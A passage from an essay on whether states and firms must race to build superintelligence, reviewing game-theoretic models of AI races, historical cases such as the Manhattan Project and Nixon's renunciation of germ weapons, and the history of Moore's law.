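Extra teams don't always increase the danger. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak, so it has little reason to take risks. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

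In all these versions somebody builds the AI. Even if every team chooses total safety, one of them has the highest score and wins. No team can stay out, and the model includes no payoff for a world without AI, so it can't show whether the teams would prefer one. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the teams were already racing and derived only how carefully they would race, although people sometimes cite the model as evidence that competition forces everyone towards advanced AI.

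### The case against entering

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, considered whether a state should enter such a race at all. They accepted two assumptions that advocates of racing make. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. That would require superintelligence to arrive too suddenly for other states to keep up, and to defeat nuclear deterrents so that those states could not retaliate. The other is that states are rational, understand all this and care most about their own survival.

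Katzke and Futerman argue that a race is extremely dangerous if these assumptions are true. A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. The project could avoid an attack if the rival didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be no rival to race against. It could also stay secret, but data centres that large are hard to hide. Or the rival might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

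Winning the race would also be dangerous. A system able to defeat every army would threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and if they developed it fast enough to outpace their rivals, they would have little time to learn how to control it. If they did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China could end democracy in America.

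Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, which makes the situation a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a race between both 1, and holding back alone 0. How sure must a state be of its rival before it holds back? Let *g* be what it gains by matching a rival's restraint instead of racing alone, and *h* the harm it suffers by holding back alone instead of racing too. Holding back is better if the rival will hold back with a probability above *h*/(*g* + *h*). Here *g* is 8 and *h* is 1, so a probability of one ninth is enough. (The trust dilemma described earlier, with its milder payoffs, needed two thirds.)

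They also give an example in which a state would still race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence, and that if it abstains there is a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead. If the United States considers Chinese domination and loss of control equally bad, it faces a 10 per cent risk by building and a 20 per cent risk by abstaining, so it builds. But an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, even if nobody's opinion about the danger of the technology had changed.

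The argument is aimed at people who expect a decisive advantage, and is weaker against a government that expects a large but ordinary one. That government has less to fear from losing, but it still has a reason to build better AI every year. Katzke and Futerman don't object to that, because they think states can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Joy and Kurzweil disagreed about whether governments can separate the two in practice.

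Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar case with different emphasis in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The three risks are being overtaken by a rival, provoking a war and losing control of the AI. They point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles, so two states might both expect to win a war. They also fear that a weaker state would let machines decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

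Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would preemptively attack a rival's project. Leaders may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking another nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

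Some people who take the danger of losing control of AI seriously think it is a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead can use some of it to work on safety. The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this argument, because when capabilities are public, a leader with a bigger lead takes fewer risks. But if both rivals speed up equally, the lead stays the same and both have less time. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China does not attack first and the American government uses its lead for safety, which they doubt the Trump administration would do.

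Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that speed also harms safety because researchers learn how to control AI partly by studying and using the best systems they have. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it, so they will have learned less by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind, and change its payoffs one at a time:

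| | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Doubt that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Count the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Trust dilemma |

On their own, the dangers of a race make the outcome worse when both states race, but a state that expects its rival to hold back still does better by racing. The game becomes a trust dilemma only if mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone, which here depends on the last two rows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached a trust dilemma earlier in the table if they had also lowered the payoff for racing alone in the second row, since a lone racer can lose control of its AI too. They do not say whether a state should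 race if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

### When a pause serves self-interest

The models described so far use hand-picked payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives its payoffs from assumptions about the race. Two states each choose to race or to pause. If one state builds superintelligence safely, it gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − *W*. *W* is the winner's advantage, and it runs from 0 (the loser gets as much as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). If either state loses control of its AI, both get −*C*. *C* has no upper limit, so the loss from a catastrophe can be many times larger than the gain from winning.

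In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses is completely safe. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. Racing makes a state more likely to win, by an amount that depends on σ, which they call technological uncertainty. When σ is small, a slight advantage almost guarantees victory, and when it is large, the outcome is closer to a coin toss.

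Take two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time and can expect 0.5. If one breaks the pause, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 per cent. Their formulas then give these expected payoffs:

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | Racing alone | Both race | Pausing alone | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Race |
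| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pause |

The policy changes at two thresholds. A state stops wanting to break a mutual pause when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *q* − 1,

where *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both are equally careful, and the e inside the brackets is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A state prefers to pause even against a rival that races when

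*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × *q* − 1.

The two equal states are in a prisoner's dilemma when *C*, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of victory, is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. So a government that thought a catastrophe just twice as bad as victory is good would prefer a mutual pause to racing alone, but it should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will too. The required confidence falls to 31 per cent when *C* is 4 and to 3 per cent when *C* is 8.

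Both thresholds fall when winning matters less. If *W* is 0.7, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. They also fall when σ rises, because recklessness then does less to decide who wins. (A wide range of capabilities has the same effect in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.)

When states are unequal, the leader can end up pausing while the follower races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both were equally careful. The follower can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the follower finds this gain worth the risk, and the leader still prefers to pause. Human players seem to behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who were losing chose unsafe development more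 often.

In that experiment's game, unsafe development earned more points in every round, whatever the other player did. But over the whole game, two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe could expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Two safe players could therefore expect more points than two unsafe ones once the risk of disaster passed about 13 per cent.

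Roussel and colleagues describe their result as a case for a moratorium, but the pause in their model is temporary. If both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence safely and collects the prize, which is where the payoff of 0.5 comes from. The model has no payoff for a permanent ban, under which nobody would get the prize. Their result therefore supports the claim that rivals could agree to delay superintelligence, but it has little bearing on whether they could agree never to build it.

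### Obstacles to restraint

Everyone in these models agrees on how dangerous the technology is, but real governments disagree. Suppose one of the two equal states puts *C* at 4 and the other puts it at 1. The second will race whatever the first does. The first would have kept to a mutual pause, but it races too because it expects its rival to race. Disagreement about the probability of catastrophe undermines a pause just as much. A government that expected the same gain in speed from racing, but put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent instead of 15 per cent, would break a pause unless *C* were at least about 38.

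Rendall and colleagues call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. When several actors each judge for themselves whether something is safe, the least cautious one decides for everybody. If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that their system is safe, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will make that mistake.

The usual reply is that opinions about the danger can change. Roussel and colleagues list signs that concern is rising, including a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But much of their evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024, and Rendall and colleagues report that the American administration in 2026 cites foreign competition as a reason not to regulate. Rendall and colleagues' reply seems more promising. No state wants its rival to lose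 control of a superintelligence, so a state that finds a way to make AI safer has a selfish reason to share it with the rival. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Rivals may also cheat. Katzke and Futerman argue that states in a trust dilemma need only moderate confidence in each other, so inspection can be far from perfect. This holds if mutual restraint is worth vastly more than racing alone, as in their payoffs. In the moratorium model with *C* at 2, states would need 79 per cent confidence, which would be much harder for inspectors to provide.

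In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study how quickly rivals need to find out about cheating. They model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, racing is stable, but so is pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does. If the risk is high, pacing is stable, and a firm no longer gains by racing at every moment when its rival does the same.

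In a version of the model where each firm can hide its newest systems for a while, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. Pacing then survives at moderate risk only if the delay is short enough, but at high risk it survives however long the delay is.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop permanently but cannot slow down. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster occurs. The same can happen if each firm suspects that the other is irrational and will never stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second.

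These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found ignorance safest, but the three papers are about different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams learn how capable their rivals are, and each makes a single choice that nobody can respond to. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. An ideal inspector would therefore report that a laboratory had paused without revealing how advanced its work was. This will be difficult because the same visit could easily reveal both.

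More players make restraint harder in most of these models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which an industry split among more firms puts more of its resources into speed. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table, a state should hold back if it is more than one third sure that its rival will too. If it has four rivals, any one of which could spoil the agreement, it has to be about 76 per cent sure of each. Roussel and colleagues reply that two players is a fair approximation for now, because so few states have the necessary computers and talent. Fudenberg and Koh's result about stopping at a definite point also extends to any number of firms, provided that all of them see each stop immediately. The last firm left running would want to stop, so the one before it can safely stop first, and so on back to the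 beginning.

Finally, decision-makers may not put the national interest first. A president faces an election every four years, and a company can profit from a race that harms the country. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the talk about a race with China comes from the technology industry, and that interest groups have exaggerated foreign threats before. This objection especially weakens the argument from one of Katzke and Futerman's three dangers, unchecked power at home. That danger gives citizens a reason to oppose a project, but an ambitious leader might see it as a reason to start one.

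The other two dangers are harder for a leader to ignore, since a nuclear war or an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill the leader as well. The objection also counts against the competition argument, which holds that states will race because racing serves their interests. If leaders often ignore those interests, it is less certain that states will race.

### What turns one game into the other

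If joining a race is better than holding back alone, the rivals are in a trust dilemma when *g* is positive and a prisoner's dilemma when it is negative. If holding back alone is better than joining a race and *g* is positive, each side holds back whatever the other does.

The same three beliefs shift both comparisons towards restraint: that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a catastrophe for everyone, that racing makes this much more likely, and that coming second is survivable. They matter even in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where nobody can leave the race. Suppose a team values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and disaster at −9. On the model's scale, where disaster is 0 and victory is 1, defeat is then worth 0.9, which gives the team an enmity of only 0.1, however much it dislikes its rivals. Five such teams with μ = 1 would all choose total safety, whereas five teams with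 an enmity of 1 would run an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

A government that expects to control superintelligence, and to be overpowered if a rival builds it first, will race even if it trusts that rival completely. Inspections therefore cannot persuade it to stop racing, but evidence that it would lose control of the superintelligence might.

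## Two earlier cases: the atomic bomb and germ weapons

Governments have had to decide before whether to keep developing a dangerous technology that a rival might also be developing. The United States kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany had given up. It abandoned germ weapons, but the Soviet Union continued to develop them.

### The race with Germany

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In the winter of 1938–39 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom, and secrecy no longer helped much. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany invaded Poland a month later.

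Germany did start a nuclear project. By the end of 1939 the physicist Werner Heisenberg had worked out that uranium 235, a rare form of uranium, could serve as an explosive. According to the historian Mark Walker, the German and American projects still had similar results in the summer of 1942.

By then the German army had already decided not to build a bomb. PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* traces the decision to the winter of 1941–42, when Germany's quick victories had stopped and the army's weapons office first asked its scientists when they could deliver a nuclear weapon. They answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would take enormous resources and not come soon. The office kept the work going in laboratories but ruled out factories. Heisenberg was just as sceptical at a meeting with the armaments minister, Albert Speer, in June 1942. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists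 express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats that meeting as decisive. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Heisenberg's later summary: "No orders were given to build atomic bombs."

Germany could have found the money. PBS reports that it spent about as much on rockets as the Americans spent on their bomb. So a rich and technically advanced state, in the middle of a world war, considered the most powerful weapon anyone had thought of and turned it down, because its experts expected it to arrive too late. (Some historians think the scientists held back on purpose. Walker considers this a legend that Heisenberg and his colleagues encouraged after the war.)

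That same June, American fears were at their height. Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German physicists were as clever and well informed as his own. They were, but they judged building a bomb harder and riskier than the Americans did.

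### When the Allies found out

The Allies learned gradually that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no significant progress, since it could easily follow Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of factories. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while other possibilities remained. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few congressmen that the United States was probably in a race, and in June he told some of the same men that it had been in one. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of a mission that searched captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time, and by the spring of 1945 the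 mission was certain of this.

Groves's caution was reasonable if losing the race would have been bad enough. Suppose a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a thousand times worse than wasting money on an unnecessary programme. Then a chance of slightly more than one in a thousand that Germany was building a bomb would have justified carrying on, and spies can rarely rule out a rival programme with that much confidence. Better intelligence therefore doesn't slow such a race unless it is almost perfect. But this calculation leaves out any harm from the American bomb itself. If a project is seriously dangerous in its own right, as superintelligence might be, a small chance that a rival is racing is no longer enough to justify it.

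Uncertainty about Germany cannot explain why the work continued after spring 1945, when nobody still doubted that the German project had failed. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had joined the project to stop Hitler from using such a weapon. When it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had given up, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Wellerstein, he was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

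Rotblat wondered why others with the same motive had stayed. The most common reason, he wrote, was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work. None of these reasons depends on a rival building a bomb. Fear of Germany got the project started, but by 1944 thousands of people had jobs, plans and hopes that depended on finishing it.

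The American government also wanted the bomb for reasons unrelated to Germany. Rotblat saw the race as a trust dilemma, so news that Germany had stopped was a reason to stop too. The government's situation was closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because a bomb that nobody else had would be useful against Japan and perhaps against the Soviet Union. Perfect information about Germany would probably not have changed its decision.

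Even so, the original mistake mattered. In its most expensive year the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American national income, which Congress would have found much harder to justify in peacetime. No other country was close to a bomb. Britain had paused its own programme for lack of resources and sent its experts to America, and the Japanese programme had not got far. If the United States had made the same decision as Germany in 1942, nobody would have had an atomic bomb in 1945. For a few years, one state's choice determined whether the technology existed, which would be impossible if the competition argument were right. We can only guess how long the delay would have lasted, but a ten-year delay would have lasted past Stalin's death in 1953, and perhaps into a better period for agreeing on controls.

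### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet bomb

After the war the United States offered to give up its monopoly, on conditions. In March 1946 an American committee proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the materials and plants for making bombs, rather than just inspect those owned by others. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He had added penalties for violators that no country could veto, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that countries would first outlaw nuclear weapons and only then discuss how to check compliance.

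Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have let the Americans keep their bombs while the Soviet Union gave up its secrecy, its own project and its veto on punishment. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The Soviet Union abstained when the United Nations commission voted on Baruch's plan on 31 December 1946, and the plan had failed within weeks.

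A better plan might not have helped. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. The aide concluded that the Russians would not accept inspection even if the Americans stopped making bombs. If the aide was right, and the Americans had stopped in 1946, the Soviet Union would have been the only country building bombs.

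The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. President Truman announced it on 23 September, and Burr (2009) describes how American scientists and the Air Force had detected it although Moscow had kept it secret. It came sooner than many in Washington expected. An American estimate in the collection of the National Security Archive held that the Soviets could not produce enough fuel before mid-1951 if they relied only on reactors that use heavy water. (They used graphite.)

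This part of the history fits the competition argument well. Once one great power had the bomb, its main rival made whatever sacrifices it took to get one, and diplomacy did not stop it. But the Americans' success also helped the Soviet Union catch up. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Soviet work accelerated after Hiroshima, which had shown that the weapon worked. Soviet spies had also passed on much of what the Manhattan Project had learned. A country that races to stay ahead of a rival therefore shows the rival that the goal is reachable, and its research may help the rival reach it.

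### The missile gap

Twelve years after Hiroshima, the United States entered another race based on false information. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. In November an official American panel warned of a coming "missile gap". Secret estimates predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground, perhaps by 1959 and almost certainly by 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, a think tank that advised the Air Force, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem. He and a colleague did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

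In 1961 new intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, compared with about forty for the United States. Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that his factories were turning missiles out like sausages, but he had never ordered a crash programme.

Ellsberg found Khrushchev's restraint more disturbing than the bad estimate. Between 1959 and 1962 the Soviet Union had its one chance to build enough missiles to disarm the United States, and it did not take it. Ellsberg had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to conquer the world as Hitler had, and he now doubted it. It is also a problem for the competition argument, which predicts that a state will seize an advantage that large. (Khrushchev's first missiles were clumsy and exposed, so he may have been waiting for better ones. The Soviet build-up began a few years later.)

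The Americans did not slow down when they learned the truth, because only people with very high clearances could see the secret estimate, the new missiles had supporters, and the Soviet Union was still hostile. As with the Manhattan Project, stopping was harder than not starting would have been.

American intelligence overestimated Germany in 1942 and the Soviet missile force in 1957, but it underestimated the Soviet bomb program in the late 1940s, so these cases don't mean that reports of a race are usually false. A government that hears a rival is close to a breakthrough should find out whether the report is true before committing itself, and should be suspicious if the report comes from the rival's own boasts.

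### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, destroy its stocks and limit research to defensive work such as vaccines. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". State Department historians describe the decision as unilateral. No treaty required it, and Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same.

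The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975 (Byron, 2012). It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but provides no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Much of it operated behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. The programme's tens of thousands of employees worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to breed antibiotic-resistant strains. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed bad meat. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president,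 admitted its existence in 1992.

Germ weapons are the closest precedent for the situation the competition argument describes. The United States gave them up, the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale for about twenty years, and the United States did not fall behind in any way that mattered.

It is hard to find anything the Soviet Union gained from its germ weapons. There is no evidence that it ever used them in war. It could not threaten anyone with them without revealing that it was breaking the treaty, and a secret arsenal could not frighten an enemy. The programme used money and skilled biologists, and it killed Soviet citizens. Its planners may have valued it as a reserve for a nuclear war, but then it would have been useful only in a war that would have ruined the country anyway.

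The United States lost little by giving up germ weapons, because anyone who released smallpox over American cities would still have faced nuclear retaliation. Germs also make poor weapons for an army, since they take days to work and can infect the side that releases them. And American research might have ended up arming poorer enemies, as Bill Joy emphasised in his account of the decision. Holding back alone was therefore hardly worse for the United States than racing, so Nixon didn't need to trust Moscow.

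This judgement benefits from hindsight. If war had broken out, the United States might have faced plague strains it couldn't treat, and its decision to go without germ weapons would have looked much less wise. It is unclear, though, how much an American arsenal would have helped, because having germ weapons doesn't protect a country from infection.

The Soviet programme was partly another race against an opponent who had stopped. Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed that they would break the convention too. Inspectors could have shown them that the American programme had ended, which might have weakened the case for cheating. But by then the Soviet programme had powerful supporters whose jobs depended on it. In the United States the programme had closed, and nobody with comparable influence was left to argue for restarting it. A decision to abstain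 or to continue can therefore become harder to reverse over time.

A secret AI programme would be more useful than a secret stock of anthrax. Germ weapons sit in storage until a war, but a government could immediately use a very capable AI for software, weapons design or further AI research. A country that abstained would then fall behind in peacetime too. Nixon's decision is good evidence that abstaining alone can be safe when the technology adds little to what a state already has, but most governments do not expect AI to add so little.

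### Other technologies that people held back

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists many valuable technologies that people have slowed or left alone, and weapons are only one of them. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, also includes nuclear power, genetically modified food and much medical research. For instance, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

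Two of Grace's examples come from human reproduction. Scientists have known how to clone mammals since the 1990s, and by 2022 hardly anyone was trying to clone people. Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants inherit, was nearly as rare. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison, though China could have welcomed a lead over the West. Grace stresses that countries held back without any explicit agreement, even though the technology might have made them more competitive.

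The slow payoff that Barnett and colleagues cite explains well why governments are not interested in cloning. It works less well for private clinics, which could charge wealthy parents at once. But the parents would be paying for a risky procedure with an uncertain benefit, so we can't tell from either example what would happen if editing became safe and reliably produced healthier or cleverer children.

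AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because of harm to others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises three of them. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might prevent $1–10 trillion of damage from global warming a year and cost only $1–10 billion, yet scientists and activists have largely blocked even the research. Italy banned nuclear power, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. During the covid pandemic, companies did not deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines faster, although doing so might have saved thousands of lives.

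Korzekwa thinks regulators can resist such large benefits because the public blames them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something that would have gone well. Restrictions can also reinforce themselves. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as engineers built more of them. After that, engineers built fewer plants and gained less experience, so the technology stayed expensive.

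The main weakness of these cases, as Korzekwa says, is that it is unclear who was tempted. A cooler planet is worth trillions to humanity, but no company can charge humanity for it. Pfizer would not have sold many more vaccines by finishing a little sooner. AI is different, because companies can charge for it. AI Impacts also searched specifically for cases of restraint, just as Barnett and colleagues searched for bans that failed. So we can't use either list to estimate how often restraint succeeds, only to show that it sometimes does.

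In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander questions whether new technologies usually involve a race. Electricity, cars and computers made a few inventors rich but hardly changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were an exception because a country either had them or did not. Alexander expects AI to be more like the stealth bomber. A country two years behind would have slightly worse AI and could catch up by copying. AI would be an exception too if it improved itself so fast that a lead of a few months became unbeatable, but he doubts that anyone could control such a system.

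One reader objected on Astral Codex Ten that the United States had led in cars from about 1900 until the 1960s, a period that included both world wars. In the Second World War, the American army had trucks where the German army still had horses. Others replied that Germany was short of oil and factories, not of knowledge about engines. If they are right, industrial capacity decided the matter, and inventing the car first would not have helped Germany much. For AI the corresponding capacity is compute, so a country short of compute could trail badly even after stealing a rival's best methods.

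### How far the cases apply to AI

Nobody could sell atomic bombs or anthrax on the open market. When Nixon closed the germ-weapons programme, drug companies could go on selling vaccines, so no industry had a reason to fight him. Zaidi and Dafoe list commercial interest among the differences between AI and early nuclear technology, since private companies do most AI research and already earn money from it. Restraint would therefore mean much more lost revenue for AI. Countries such as Italy restricted nuclear power even though it had customers, but each country acted separately, and none risked being conquered because a rival had cheaper electricity.

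Whether a joint halt could work depends partly on how easily each side can check that the other has stopped. Germ weapons were nearly the worst case, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, and a huge programme stayed hidden for years. Nuclear weapons were much easier to monitor, and the Americans detected the first Soviet test from outside the country. AI lies between the two. Large data centres are easy to find, but Korzekwa notes that one training an AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control fails in this situation, because inspectors would have to look so closely that they would learn military and commercial secrets. A limit on the number of chips in one place would be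 easier to check than a limit on what the chips do, but it would also stop a lot of harmless work.

The number of countries or companies that could do the work also matters. During the war, only the United States had the spare resources to build an atomic bomb quickly, so its decision mattered a great deal. Zaidi and Dafoe think it is easier to start developing AI than it was to start developing nuclear technology. That is true of AI in general, but frontier AI still needs so much compute that it resembles the bomb more than germ weapons in this respect. Restraint would also have to be stricter than it has been for nuclear power. Two reactors are about twice as dangerous as one, so limiting their number reduces the danger, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence might cause a global disaster.

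The danger of the atomic bomb was also obvious to people after Hiroshima, whereas many of the dangers of AI are still theoretical. A frightening AI accident might make restraint easier, but Hiroshima both frightened people and accelerated the Soviet programme, because it demonstrated the bomb's power as well as its danger. An accident that showed an AI escaping its makers' control would probably encourage restraint more than one that showed how much damage an AI could do for its owner.

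Finally, sceptics suspect that people hold back only when they have little to gain. The record mostly supports them. Nixon gave up a weapon he considered almost useless, cloning would not benefit governments for decades, and Germany abandoned work on a bomb it expected to arrive too late. Khrushchev's missiles are the best exception, but he changed course within a few years. I know of no great power that permanently gave up something it believed would give it a large, quick and usable advantage over its rivals.

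But each of these cases depended on the expected payoff, which people can misjudge. In 1942, German and American scientists had the same physics but advised their governments differently. Heisenberg's caution led Germany to stop, while Compton's alarm led the United States to speed up.

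## Moore's law and three-dimensional chips

Germany gave up on the atomic bomb because its experts expected it to cost too much and arrive too late. Many people think no government or company will have that reason to give up superintelligence, because computing gets cheaper every year. Their main evidence is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electrical switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Ray Kurzweil added that when flat chips stop improving, three-dimensional chips will continue the trend.

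### What Moore claimed in 1965 and 1975

Moore's law began as a claim about cost. Packaging a simple chip costs nearly as much as packaging a complicated one, so adding components spreads that cost over more of them. But if a chip has too many components, manufacturers have to throw away more of the chips they make. At any given time, therefore, some number of components per chip makes each component as cheap as possible. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this projection on five data points.

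The forecast held up, and ten years later Gordon Moore, by then at Intel, worked out why in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). He calculated that the most complex chips had improved about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, or layouts that wasted less space. But designers had almost no wasted space left to remove, and Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling would slow to once every two years by the end of the decade.

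The trend had three separate causes, though it looked like a single smooth curve, and the most important cause was about to run out. The same can happen to any exponential trend in computing.

### Why smaller transistors stopped getting faster

Moore's law counts components. For about thirty years chips also got faster, for a reason that Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, had worked out. The power that a switching transistor uses is proportional to

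capacitance × voltage² × frequency,

where capacitance measures how much charge it takes to flip the switch, and frequency is how often the switch flips. If engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size, the capacitance falls to 0.7 and each transistor takes up half the area. If they lower the voltage in proportion, the transistor can also switch about 1.4 times as fast. The first column of figures below shows the result, and the other two show what happens if the voltage cannot fall.

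| After shrinking to 0.7 | Voltage falls too | Voltage fixed | Voltage and frequency fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage² | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 | 0.7 |
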